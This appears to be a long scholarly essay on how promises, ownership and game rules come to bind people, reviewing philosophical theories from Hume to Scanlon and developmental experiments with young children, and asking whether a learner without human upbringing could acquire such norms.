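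In *Collective Acceptance and the Is-Ought Argument*, Hindriks (2012) traces the weakness in Searle's argument to an unstated premise that a community's acceptance of a rule can create obligations without any moral principle. Hindriks shows that the same reasoning works for money. If a bill is legal tender, a creditor has to accept it as payment for a debt. He thinks Searle never explained why acceptance should have this power, and that Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment explains it better, because people who commit themselves together are answerable to each other. Michael Bratman disagrees, holding that shared intentions create obligations only in combination with something of value, such as the assurance people give one another.

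Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment between its maker and its recipient. On her view, the two castaways could bind each other without belonging to a larger society, as long as each openly showed that they were ready to be committed.

The anthropologist also shows that a learner can understand a practice well without being bound by it. She could predict who will pay, who will complain and what excuses will work. She might also understand that the practice depends on acceptance, but none of this would give her a reason to keep a promise of her own.

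### The spear and the boomerang

In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) contrasts practice views with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. He defended a theory of the second kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In its best-known example, two strangers with no shared customs stand on either side of a river. One's spear and the other's boomerang have each landed on the opposite bank. The spear's owner leads the other to expect an exchange, gets his spear back and walks off, which is wrong even though the two share no practice of promising.

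Scanlon explains the wrong of breaking a promise by general duties not to mislead people. If I have raised a false expectation, I may be able to meet some of these duties by warning you in time or making good your loss. The duty to keep a promise is stricter. If I knowingly assure you that I will do something, because you want that assurance, and we both understand what I am doing, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification.

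Pomona College's notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) illustrate the difference with Scanlon's case of the guilty secret. A man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him, and you do. He would have acted the same way if you had refused, so he has lost nothing by relying on you and there is nothing to compensate. You still wrong him if you tell the story, because he wanted to be sure you would not.

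This account is right about who is wronged when a promise is broken, but it seems circular. Suppose Ann promises to mow Ben's lawn. On this account, she has to mow it because Ben expects her to. But Ben expects her to because she has promised, and so has to mow it. If her duty depends on his expectation, the duty can't be his reason for expecting her to mow the lawn.

If Ben thinks Ann is honest, he can believe that she now intends to mow the lawn, but not that she will still intend to later, because honest people change their minds. The man at the river has nothing more to gain from the bargain once he holds his spear. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace proposed a hybrid that brings back the convention Scanlon wanted to do without. In their account, a social practice gives people their reason to trust, and the betrayal of that trust explains who is wronged.

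He also discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him. When this man borrows money and promises to repay it, his promise creates no expectation that he will, yet he surely ought to. Rawls's account can easily explain why, since the man did what counts as promising under the practice.

Hume could accept that the man at the river behaved badly but deny that he broke a promise. The case shows at most that two people can wrong each other without sharing a convention. Both presumably grew up among other people, and each may have learned an idea of fair exchange there. The case therefore doesn't show that a being with no upbringing could have made the offer or seen what was wrong with walking off.

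### What does the sign mean?

Anscombe raised a more basic circularity problem. A promise is a sign by which a speaker binds himself. The sign means that the speaker is now bound, and what binds him is having given the sign. Someone who did not already know what it was to be bound in this way could not learn it from this explanation. Hume had made a similar point about willing a new obligation. The obligation would consist only in having been willed, so there would be nothing for the person to will.

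Anscombe's solution starts with how adults train children. At first, an adult who says "you can't take that" also holds the child back. Later, the words alone stop the child. The child responds to "can't" and "have to" before he can define them, and he can then be taught "you have to, you promised" as he would be taught a move in a game.

Her circle would stop anyone from inventing promises by definition, but it need not stop a newcomer from learning to recognize them. As with squirrel pelts, he can start from what people do. He hears certain words, sees that the speaker usually acts on them later, and notices that the listener complains if the speaker doesn't. But watching cannot give him a reason to count the complaint as justified.

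The German philosopher Adolf Reinach (1883–1917) thought no training was needed. In a 1913 monograph, he argued that a promise by its nature gives the listener a claim and the speaker an obligation. He regarded this as a structure that reason can discover, distinct from moral norms and enacted law. Roman law, for instance, created one kind of obligation only through a set question and answer: "Do you promise?" "I promise." Reinach could say that such rules determine what a court will enforce but don't change what a promise is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adolf Reinach* credits his monograph with anticipating parts of Searle's theory.

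If he is right, two rational beings who had never lived in a society could make promises to each other as soon as they could communicate, and a learner could discover what a promise is by thinking about it. But saying that the claim arises by nature doesn't explain why it arises to someone who doesn't already see it, and Anscombe's question about what the sign means is still unanswered.

More recent authors keep Reinach's idea that people can bind themselves directly, and justify it by the value of having this power. David Owens thinks that people want authority over one another's actions for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of you, not just a reliable forecast that you will drive me. Shiffrin argues that people need the power to promise in order to have close relationships, just as they need the power to give or refuse consent. Neither thinks a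 creature would need an established practice in order to promise, though Shiffrin thinks it would need the right sort of relationships. Both accounts share a weakness, because a power could be very useful even if nobody had it.

### Three-year-olds with stickers

Children use promises long before they can explain them. In studies published in 1988, the psychologist Janet Astington told children short stories and asked whether a character had promised. Younger schoolchildren tended to say that the speaker had promised only if he did what he had said he would do, which means that a promise, as they used the word, could not be broken. Some also counted predictions about events outside the speaker's control as promises.

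Their behavior suggests that they know more than this. Patricia Kanngiesser, Bahar Köymen and Michael Tomasello (2017) ran three experiments with 278 children aged three and five. In the first, children helped a partner who had promised to share some stickers but then kept the stickers. Children of both ages protested, and some appealed to the promise. In the second, children who had agreed to promise to continue a dull cleaning task kept at it longer than children who had not, and more often said they had to. The third compared a promise with a simple reminder to clean, and the children who had promised still worked longer.

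The last comparison matters most because it makes an explanation based only on keeping the task in mind unlikely. The protests are harder to interpret. The children had lost stickers they were counting on, so Scanlon's and Rawls's theories both predict their anger. A better test would have a child watch someone break a promise to a stranger who had never believed it. If the child still objected, disappointed trust could not be the whole explanation.

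There is less evidence from outside Western countries. Kanngiesser, Jahnavi Sunderarajan and Jan Woike (2021) found that adolescents in India cheated less after promising to be honest. This shows the effect of promises in another society, but not whether promises depend on a society. By the age of three, a child has heard "but you promised" from people who meant it, so even the youngest children in these experiments had already received the training that Anscombe describes and Reinach thought unnecessary.

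## How do children come to understand ownership?

Children encounter ownership earlier and more often than promises. Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, note that most quarrels between children aged two to five are about property, and that mothers ask toddlers as young as 13 months to leave other children's toys alone.

Ownership is invisible, so these toddlers have to rely on clues. As Blake, Ganea and Harris (2012) point out, the most obvious clue, who is holding the toy, is often misleading. A child holding a truck may own it, or may have borrowed, found or snatched it.

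### First words and first quarrels

Six-month-olds do not fight over toys. By nine months, babies protest when another baby takes something from them, but they can do this without understanding ownership, because wanting the thing is reason enough to object to losing it.

A better sign that children understand ownership comes later. In 1982 observations cited by Blake and Harris, Bakeman and Brownlee watched what happened after one child took a toy from another. At 18 months, takers resisted just as much whoever tried to get the toy next, but at 44 months they resisted less if it was the child who had it first.

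By the age of two, children use words such as "mine", and soon they talk about "Maria's necklace" when Maria is not there. They can point to Mommy's toothbrush. They also know which things to take to upset a brother or sister, so they can recognize ownership without respecting it. When two-year-olds shout "Mine!", they are usually right, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values*.

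Children learn much about ownership by listening. In *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership*, Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman (2013) report that two-year-olds use what people say to learn who owns what. Three- and four-year-olds believe statements about ownership even when someone other than the stated owner is holding the object.

### Working out who the owner is

Often nobody says who owns a thing. Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, told children about two characters who had the same toy, one after the other, and asked whose it was. Three- and four-year-olds chose the character who had it first. Two-year-olds did so only if the toy lay between the characters when the children heard the question.

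A further experiment ruled out the possibility that children pick whichever character they first connect with the toy. Three- and four-year-olds also had trouble setting aside their preference for the first character, even when the story contained evidence that this character was not the owner. They managed it in some situations, such as when one character gave another a wrapped box.

The children's rule protects whoever had the toy first, even after someone else has taken it, whereas "holder keeps" in the ownership game would protect even a thief. To apply the children's rule, a child therefore has to remember who had the toy first. Friedman, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2013), in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, argue that children favor the first possessor because they reason about an object's history. On this account, they infer that a boy who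 had the ball first probably got it earlier in some way that made it his. When asked why a boy owns a rock, four- and five-year-olds often say that he found it, and they say that a girl owns a drawing because she made it. Three-year-olds do not give explanations like these.

Children also infer ownership from who controls permission. When four- and five-year-olds see one character allow or forbid another to use an object, they think the first character owns it. Older three-year-olds make the same inference when one character stops another by refusing permission, but not when the character does so in some other way.

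Permission seems a more revealing clue to ownership than first possession, because the power to say no is a large part of ownership. But Nancekivell and colleagues point out that children could use this clue without knowing that ownership includes that power. They may only have noticed that people who say "no, you can't" tend to be owners, just as three-year-olds guess that a doll belongs to a girl because most of the dolls they have seen belonged to girls.

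### Birthday presents and stolen toys

A child who always names the first possessor as the owner will be wrong about gifts, even though the same rule gives the right answer for thefts. Blake and Harris therefore compared the two in an experiment with 179 children aged two to five, most of them tested at a science museum. Each child watched two stories acted out with dolls. In one, Jill takes a toy horse from her bedroom, wraps it and gives it to Sarah at Sarah's birthday party. In the other, Billy brings a toy to the park, and John takes it while Billy is getting a drink of water. The experimenter then asked whose toy it was now, who could take it home, and whether the second child had to give it back. A second experiment, with 96 children, used adult characters and objects such as a lamp and a bucket.

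The table shows what percentage of each age group gave at least five correct answers out of six, and what percentage favored the first possessor at least five times out of six.

| Age | Correct, child characters | Correct, adult characters | First possessor, child characters | First possessor, adult characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 31 | 50 | 44 |
| 3 | 37 | 29 | 29 | 39 |
| 4 | 42 | 26 | 15 | 19 |
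| 5 | 73 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

A child who guessed every time would have an 11 percent chance of meeting either standard. Half of the two-year-olds therefore had a real preference for the first possessor, while the 19 percent who did well in the first experiment is not far above chance. In that experiment, 75 percent of five-year-olds also gave suitable reasons for treating the two stories differently, such as that it was a birthday present or that Billy had it first. Only 30 percent of four-year-olds did.

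In both stories about adults, a third of four-year-olds sided with whoever had the object at the end, so they wrongly let a thief keep a stolen lamp. Blake and Harris suggest that children this age have seen adults confiscate toys and punish children for taking things, but have rarely if ever seen an adult punished for stealing. If so, the mistake was a reasonable conclusion from what they had seen. Blake and Harris are cautious about this explanation, because the two sets of stories differed in other ways too.

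A two-year-old would make a birthday girl give back her present, possibly because parents send mixed messages about ownership. In families with a two-year-old and a four-year-old, parents settling quarrels backed the first possessor and the current possessor about equally often, so a child might fall back on the rule that things stay with whoever had them first. Children might also have inherited this preference, since some animals defer to first possessors, but Blake and Harris doubt this because among other primates a dominant animal's claim overrides first possession.

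Finally, they suggest that a change of owner is hard to keep track of. In an experiment by Ganea and colleagues, toddlers heard that Lucy, a toy frog in another room, had got wet. When asked to fetch Lucy, 22-month-olds picked the wet frog over a dry frog and a wet pig, but 19-month-olds did not. A wet frog at least looks wet when the child finds it, whereas the horse looks the same after it passes from Jill to Sarah.

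Noles and Keil (2019), in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, doubt that five-year-olds have a mature understanding of transfers. Young children had done well only in stories with birthdays or wrapped presents, so they may have learned what happens at birthday parties rather than how giving works in general. Noles and Keil wrote 14 stories about giving, selling, lending, losing and stealing, none of which involved birthdays. Seven- and eight-year-olds still tended to treat the first possessor as the owner, but nine- and ten-year-olds did not. This tendency nearly disappeared when the child was a party to the transfer. Children apparently understand transfers they take part in well before those they only hear about. This would explain why a seven-year-old who misjudges a story about a sale seldom gets into trouble over her own things.

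### Whose clay is it?

Making something new also overrides first possession. In *The Effect of Creative Labor on Property-Ownership Transfer by Preschool Children and Adults* (Kanngiesser, Gjersoe and Hood, 2010), an experimenter and a participant borrowed pieces of modeling clay from each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *An intuitive sense of property* reports that each person started with clay animals, such as blue ducks or red butterflies, and that the borrower turned an animal into something new, such as an elephant, just held it for a while, or snipped off a small piece.

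When one person borrowed another's clay, participants more often said that it now belonged to the borrower if the borrower had made something new with it. How long the borrower handled the clay made no difference. The effect of making something new was much stronger in preschool children than in adults, who were more inclined to say that the clay still belonged to its original owner.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own things by working on them. Preschoolers seem to apply a similar rule, even when the material already belongs to someone else. A child who also thinks that the first person to possess a thing owns it will sometimes have to choose between the two rules, so even at this age understanding ownership involves more than one rule.

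### Defending a stranger's hat

In all these experiments, children answer questions about owners, which a child could do perfectly and still see nothing wrong with theft. So in *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) looked at what two- and three-year-olds do when they see someone interfere with property. A puppet took an object that belonged to the puppet, the child or a third party, and then tried to throw it away.

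Children of both ages often protested when the puppet took an object that belonged to them. Only the three-year-olds protested more when the puppet took a third party's object than when it took its own. For example, they would tell the puppet to stop if it tried to steal someone else's hat.

Defending one's own toy is weak evidence of understanding ownership as a norm, because wanting the toy is enough to explain it. Nine-month-olds protest too, and many animals fight for what they hold. A child who objects on someone else's behalf loses nothing herself, so she seems to be treating ownership as binding on everyone. Children also protested less when the puppet threw away its own hat, which suggests they didn't simply dislike seeing a hat in the garbage.

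The children might instead have felt sorry for whoever was about to lose the hat. To test this, an experimenter could have the puppet take back its own hat from someone who badly wanted to keep it. A child moved only by sympathy would protest, but one who cared about ownership would not. The result for two-year-olds is also ambiguous. Nancekivell and colleagues note that two-year-olds may recognize other people's rights but lack the motivation to step in, just as adults often lack the motivation to help someone in need.

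Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2013) found that young children sometimes defend what people are allowed to do, as well as enforcing prohibitions. An owner is entitled to let someone else use her things, and children may stand up for that person. To do this, a child has to track who may do what and who may decide that, which is close to what Searle means by the rights and duties attached to a status.

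### Do adults teach it?

Hobbes, Hume and Searle regarded ownership as a human invention. *Property Values* illustrates this view by comparing ownership to traffic rules, which people made up to prevent accidents. Perhaps they made up ownership to prevent fights. If so, babies should start with no expectations about ownership, and children should learn about it gradually from people who already understand it.

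The article's main evidence against this is that children know a lot about ownership by the age of three and care about it more than adults do. In one story, a girl is using a crayon to make a card when the boy who owns the crayon asks for it back. Children aged three to seven mostly sided with the boy, while many adults sided with the girl. When the crayon belonged to the teacher instead, both children and adults let the girl keep using it. If children learned the importance of ownership from adults, they should not care about it more than adults do. In Science News' *Kids own up to ownership*, the psychologist Ori Friedman suggests that parents instead teach children when to disregard ownership, such as when to lend a toy.

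I do not think this refutes the cultural account. Two-year-olds also know hundreds of words, which are conventions they can only have learned from other people. And learners often apply a rule more strictly than their teachers do. English-speaking children say "goed" and "mouses", which they did not hear from adults. A parent who says "it's his, give it back" fifty times and explains the exceptions twice could easily produce a child who sides with the boy.

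On the cultural account, a learner without the dispositions humans evolved has no special disadvantage. Like a child, it would need many examples and corrections, and it should learn a society's unusual property rules as easily as its ordinary ones. The account offers less explanation of why such a learner would care whether others followed the rules.

### Do children have a theory of ownership?

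Another view is that children have a naive theory of ownership, a small set of principles that they apply to new cases without being taught each one. One principle could be that whoever makes a thing owns it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a theory could descend from the way animals defend territory, or it could grow out of people's sense that they are entitled to control their own bodies.

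An experiment described in *Property Values* supports the link between ownership and the body. Four-year-olds and adults heard about a boy who touched either a girl's hair or her teddy bear. They thought this was fine if the girl approved and wrong if she did not, whether he touched her hair or the bear. Children may therefore see a person's things as something like extensions of the person. But adults tell children to ask first in both cases, and a child who had learned only that rule would give the same answers.

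If the theory is right, a learner without the principles could memorize who owns what in a household and still misjudge who owns something new. Children extend ownership to things they have been taught little about, such as ideas, which by the age of six they judge to belong to whoever had them first. A learner without a body, or any sense that its body is its own, would also lack the experience that supposedly gives ownership its force. It might be able to learn the principles from examples, as a person can learn the grammar of a foreign language, but it would not know in advance which principles to expect.

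### Boyer's two systems

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer rejects both accounts in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2022). He calls the appeal to social norms ad hoc, and objects that a naive theory of ownership relies on assumptions about possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. In his view, intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two evolved systems, neither of which is specific to ownership. One handles competition over resources, as in the hawk-dove game, and exists in many species. The other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing and trade.

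The competitive system tracks how people interact with objects, including whether someone has been seen with an object, defended it or changed it. It combines these cues to estimate how strongly the person is connected to the object. A strong connection can produce the sense that she would fight for it, or that it is hers. The cooperative system explains why others hold back even when they could win, since they gain more by getting along with her.

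This theory has the advantage of allowing for stronger and weaker claims. People feel they have some claim to their seat on a bus or their place in a queue, though they own neither. Squatters seem to have some claim to a house that everybody agrees is not theirs. Rules that divide people into owners and non-owners do not easily account for such cases.

In *Ownership and Willingness to Compete for Resources*, one of 31 commentaries on *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, Friedman (2023) calls the theory a major advance but argues that people's willingness to fight for something too often fails to match whether they own it. People own things that they do not want, and young children know this. A hungry child will fight harder for a sandwich, but being hungry does not make him its owner. Friedman also imagines that Beth sees Anna trying to catch a butterfly and catches it first.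 Adults, children and courts usually say in such cases that Beth owns the butterfly, but it is far from clear that she would fight harder for it than Anna would.

Friedman also objects that keeping track of how much everyone wants everything would be overwhelming, and that ownership makes this unnecessary. Once we know that Beth owns a piece of land, we can assume that she owns the things on it, including some she has never noticed. After that, we only need to watch for events such as a sale. Hindriks and Guala argue that the word "owner" saves effort in much the same way. Friedman proposes keeping the principles of a naive theory but allowing them to conflict, so that a person can feel that a bus seat is hers without believing it.

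Other researchers would replace one or both of Boyer's systems. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023) think that ownership grows out of an extended sense of self, through what people invest in things and how they control them. André, Fitouchi and Baumard (2023) trace the moral side of ownership to reciprocal contracts instead of competition. Tatone (2023) argues that young children could draw the same conclusions from simpler concepts of possession, so we need not credit them with a concept of ownership. This is plausible for toddlers who only keep track of who has what, but less so for a three-year-old who defends a stranger's claim to a hat after a puppet has taken possession of it.

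The order in which children develop raises another problem for Boyer's model. On that model, respecting a person's property is the foundation, and defending it against others builds on that. Children seem to do these things in the opposite order. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet takes someone's hat, but preschoolers and older children still take each other's toys. Similarly, three-year-olds say they should share half of their stickers with another child, then keep more than half. Children can therefore treat a norm as binding, at least on others, before they reliably follow it.

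In his response to the commentaries, *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (2023), Boyer treats social norms of property as a product of this psychology. On this view, culture still plays a role, but a later one than in the traffic-rule account.

Boyer's theory is the least encouraging for a learner without human dispositions. Such a learner could record who has held, defended and altered each object, and it might predict quarrels very well. But if it did not compete for things or gain from cooperating, it would lack both sources of the intuition. It would have to learn from human judgments how much each clue counts, and it would have no stake of its own in respecting anyone's claim. It might do better if its designers gave it scarce resources to compete for and partners it needed, because the theory requires the two systems but not a human body.

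### What five-year-olds have not shown

At five, children still have a narrower idea of an owner's rights than adults do. Four- and five-year-olds sometimes deny that owners may alter their things or use them in new ways. Noles and Keil also report that children do not think owners have the right to destroy their property.

Much less is known about who children think can own things. They judge that a computer is more likely to belong to an adult than to a child, but that is a guess about who has computers. To understand who can own things, they would also need to decide whether babies, dogs, clubs and the dead can be owners. Nancekivell and colleagues listed this question among those researchers had barely studied.

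These experiments also do not show that children know ownership depends on other people's recognition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a library user who starts to feel that a table is hers because she always sits there. If she told someone else to leave it, few people would take her side. A child who understood that ownership depends on recognition would know why the library user's feeling does not make the table hers.

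A five-year-old could pass every test described here while believing that ownership is a hidden property that a toy gets from its history. Children can say "she made it" or "he had it first" without referring to what anyone else accepts. To find out what they believe, an experimenter would have to keep the history the same and change what the community accepts. For example, the experimenter could describe a boy finding a rock, first in a village where finders keep what they find and then in one where everything found belongs to the chief, and ask who owns the rock in each.

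## When do children treat arbitrary rules as binding?

A three-year-old who defends a stranger's hat from a puppet may only feel sorry for the stranger. Researchers can rule out sympathy by studying games, because nobody gets hurt when a player puts a block in the wrong hole. Game rules are also arbitrary, so a child who insists on one cannot be doing so because she worked out that breaking it does harm.

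### Piaget's marble players

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the psychologist Jean Piaget studied how children understand rules by playing marbles with Swiss boys. He watched how they played and asked them where the rules came from and whether a boy could invent a new one. Young boys told him that the rules came from fathers, town councillors or God, and that nobody could change them. A ten-year-old admitted that he could make up a new rule, but said that playing by it would be cheating even if all his friends wanted to. Older boys accepted that players could change a rule if they all agreed.

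The boys who considered the rules sacred also broke them constantly, often without noticing. They treated the rules as binding only in what they said, and they had no idea that the rules depended on acceptance.

Piaget thought that young children take rules from adults, whom they respect, and learn only by playing with equals that rules can come from agreement. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built on this work and argued that, until about the age of six, children understand "wrong" as little more than "likely to be punished". If so, a young child should see hitting someone and wearing pajamas to school as the same kind of wrong.

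### Pajamas and swings

Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel doubted this. In the 1970s he began telling children about a child who did something wrong, such as pushing another child off a swing, and then asking questions like these:

- Would it still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it?
- Would it be wrong at a school in another country?
- Why is it wrong?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children could tell moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday, often earlier. They said that hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the principal said, because it hurts. They said that calling a teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it, citing what people expect or what the teacher says.

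A four-year-old who thinks wearing pajamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it already knows that the rule depends on somebody's decision. Piaget thought children her age understood less than this, but it falls short of understanding that such rules depend on collective acceptance. She may think that teachers have a natural power to set rules, and earlier research suggests that preschoolers believe only adults can change them.

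Later critics found cases that fit neither pattern. Orthodox Jewish children said no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but did not think the rules held everywhere. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked adults about a dinner guest who spits in his own water glass before drinking from it. The adults tended to think this was wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and Nichols concluded that strong feelings such as disgust can make a rule seem independent of authority. When the psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 percent of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, so perceived harm may still explain the judgments.

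Richard Shweder and colleagues made a similar objection based on interviews with Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, who condemned a son for eating chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel replied that the interviewees believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they too were objecting to harm. Other critics pointed out that most studies had used schoolyard offenses, and that the pattern did not hold when researchers asked about whipping or slavery.

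These disputes are mainly about where people draw the line between moral and conventional rules, and whether harm explains it. They do not undermine the finding that four-year-olds treat hitting differently from wearing pajamas. But as with ownership, children's answers do not show whether they would hold anyone to a rule, and two-year-olds cannot answer such questions.

### A game called daxing

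Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether children would object when a puppet did an action the wrong way. An adult showed 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds unfamiliar objects, such as a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a block and a wooden bat. She pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and called this "daxing". She also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, the puppet said it would dax, but tilted the board instead.

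In the control condition, the adult performed both actions without naming either and presented them as equally good options. Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tilted the board as before. A child who simply preferred using the bat would have had as much reason to object here.

The researchers counted an objection as normative protest if it referred to a right or wrong way of doing things, as in "It does not go like this!" They counted commands such as "Take the stick!" separately as imperative protest, since a command may express only a wish. Three-year-olds produced more normative protest when tilting was a mistake than when it was not. Two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers counted both kinds of protest together.

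A further experiment used the same game in both conditions and varied only Max's announcement. Another 24 three-year-olds learned a version of daxing in which a half-red, half-blue block served as a die. When it landed blue side up, a player could put a block into the matching hole in a wall. Max then began building with the blocks. Children often objected if he had said he wanted to dax too, but seldom if he had said he would rather build. The announcement accounted for about half of the variation in normative protest, leaving aside differences between individual children. Two-year-olds played a simpler version without the die and also objected more when Max claimed to be playing, though almost always without normative words.

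Three-year-olds therefore apply "blocks go in the holes" only in a particular context, which Searle calls context C, and not to blocks in general. A player can enter that context or stay out of it just by what he says.

*Young children's protest: what it can (not) tell us about early normative understanding* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) rightly questions what this method can show. Two- and three-year-olds also correct adults who say false things, such as that a dog is on a mat when it is not. So when Max said he was going to dax and then built a tower, some children may have objected because his actions did not match his words. Wording such as "it does not go like this" better fits an objection to the move itself, but it does not rule out the other explanation.

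A child's silence is even harder to interpret. Children who had corrected Max more often in warm-up tasks also protested more during the games, so some of the children who stayed silent may have noticed his mistakes but been too shy to speak.

The philosopher Ingar Brinck argues in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so these experiments offer limited evidence about how children come to understand such norms. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves warn that games may be easier to understand than institutions such as property, which depend on many other legal and economic ideas. A child can learn the whole game of daxing in a few minutes without knowing what a sale or a debt is.

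### The snail shell

In the daxing experiments, an adult taught the game, and in one experiment she also showed which action was a mistake. Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler and colleagues removed the teaching in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). As Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) describe in *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms*, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. The stranger did not say that this was the way to do it. Children copied the action and protested when somebody else used the junk differently. They did not infer a norm if the adult had marked the action as an accident.

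Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they readily infer norms. Children also infer what members of a group should do from what the group usually does. When they learn that most Hibbles, an imaginary people, wear red, they infer that a new Hibble should wear red too.

This habit is useful for a newcomer, because much of what adults deliberately do with objects follows some custom. But the children treated the snail-shell rule as binding even though it did not exist, since nobody had accepted it.

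### Who can make a rule, and who can change it?

Three-year-olds do take agreement into account when they watch people make a rule. In another 2016 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a child and several puppets discussed how to play a new game. If everyone agreed on a rule, children enforced it against a player who later broke it. They did not enforce it if anyone had dissented, even when 90 percent had agreed.

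One stranger with a snail shell can persuade children that there is a rule, while nine people out of ten in a discussion cannot, possibly because the children assumed the stranger was following a rule that already existed. In the discussion, they could see that no rule existed yet and that the players had failed to make one.

*Children's Developing Understanding of the Conventionality of Rules* (Hardecker, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2017) compared rules that children had made with rules they had learned from an adult. Groups of three children received a box of ropes, blocks and marbles. Half of the groups invented a game. The other half tried to find out how "the game" went until an adult came back and taught them a game that one of the inventing groups had made up, so both sets of children played by the same rules. In 16 of the 20 inventing groups at each age, at least one child explicitly asked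 the others to agree to a suggestion.

A puppet then asked each child to teach it the game, broke a rule, and proposed four changes. It suggested tapping an object on the floor twice before playing, and giving the game a different goal. It also asked whether other children could play with a different goal, and whether someone with broken arms could use his feet. The table shows the percentage of children who responded in each way, counting only a clear yes for the four changes. The last row gives the average answer about all four changes, on a scale from −2 (no) to 2 (yes).

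| | Age 5, taught | Age 5, invented | Age 7, taught | Age 7, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the game in normative language | 82 | 73 | 88 | 82 |
| Protested in normative language | 36 | 35 | 54 | 48 |
| Allowed the extra taps | 45 | 72 | 67 | 83 |
| Allowed a new goal | 42 | 72 | 29 | 38 |
| Allowed other children a new goal | 46 | 86 | 51 | 63 |
| Allowed the use of feet | 45 | 80 | 75 | 57 |
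| Average willingness to change | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Five-year-olds enforced rules they had made up minutes earlier about as often as rules from an adult, even though they were willing to change their own. Children can therefore treat a rule as binding without thinking it unchangeable. Even the five-year-olds who had learned the game from an adult were divided about changing it, whereas Piaget would have expected most of them to refuse.

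The experiment does not show which part of inventing a game made five-year-olds more flexible. The inventors knew where the rules came from, while many of the other children did not, and the inventors had learned the rules from peers instead of an adult. Agreeing to the rules seems to have mattered more than thinking of them, since children who had mainly suggested the rules were not significantly more flexible than those who had gone along.

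Seven-year-olds were as willing to change an adult's rules as their own, but less willing than five-year-olds to change rules they had invented. Hardecker and colleagues suggest that older children are prouder of their ideas or take their agreements more seriously. But most seven-year-old inventors accepted two extra taps, while only 38 percent accepted a new goal. They may instead have thought that a new goal would make it a different game, as chess would be if nobody could be in check. This would also explain why more of them were happy for other children to play with the new goal.

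No child was asked whether the rule would still exist if everyone forgot it or stopped caring about it. A child who knows that players may change a rule is close to understanding that the rule depends on acceptance, but could still think it stays in force by itself until people change it.

### What "we" do

Tomasello and his colleagues explain children's attachment to rules by shared intentionality, the ability to have goals and attitudes as one of "us". Searle's violinist has such a goal when she plays her part in *our* symphony. Around their first birthday, infants begin to understand that other people have goals. In their second year, they start to play and solve problems with a partner. Because both partners want the same thing and each has a part to play, either can see when the other makes a mistake. Over the following years, children extend this "we" from a partner to a whole community.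 In *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012), Schmidt and Tomasello argue that children enforce their community's norms because they identify with it.

Another explanation is that children learn norms much as they learn other things, by noticing what people do, copying it, and paying attention when an adult is clearly teaching them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes holds a similar view. She thinks infants start with general abilities to learn associations and statistical patterns, and begin to think about what people ought to do only much later, with the help of language, an understanding of other minds and learning from their culture.

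Children copy a great deal, but not blindly. If an adult performs some useless steps before opening a box, children often repeat the steps and protest when someone else leaves them out. But they drop the steps when the aim is to be efficient.

Some evidence counts against the simplest accounts of how children learn norms. Children can infer a norm without a lesson, since they protested in the snail-shell experiment and also when Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, removed phrases such as "this is the way it goes". They also do not simply count how many people do something, since a majority of 90 percent did not satisfy them.

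The best evidence for the "we" account is that children criticize members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking the rules of a game, but hold both equally to moral rules and to sensible ways of getting something done. We would expect this if children regard the rules of a game as *ours*. But children could also have learned from experience that outsiders often play by different rules, while hitting hurts people everywhere and a dry pen doesn't work for anyone.

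A rich enough account of learning could also explain the snail shell result. By the age of three, a child has seen thousands of deliberate actions that turned out to be customary ways of doing things, and may reasonably assume that the next one is too. Schmidt and Rakoczy concede that most theories in this field are still too vague to yield predictions that would decide between them.

If Tomasello is right, a learner that has never shared a goal with anyone could memorize every rule of a community without regarding any of them as its own. If norms are instead learned like other regularities, the learner would need enough examples to regard the rules as its own and, on Heyes's view, would also need language and some understanding of other minds.

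Adult language is the hardest influence to remove. Even if an experimenter avoids saying "this is how it goes", a three-year-old has already heard it many times at home. In *The reasons young children give to peers when explaining their judgments* (2018), pairs of three- and five-year-olds punished characters for offenses such as putting a yellow toy in a green box. The children mostly justified the punishment by citing the rule, much as an adult might have.

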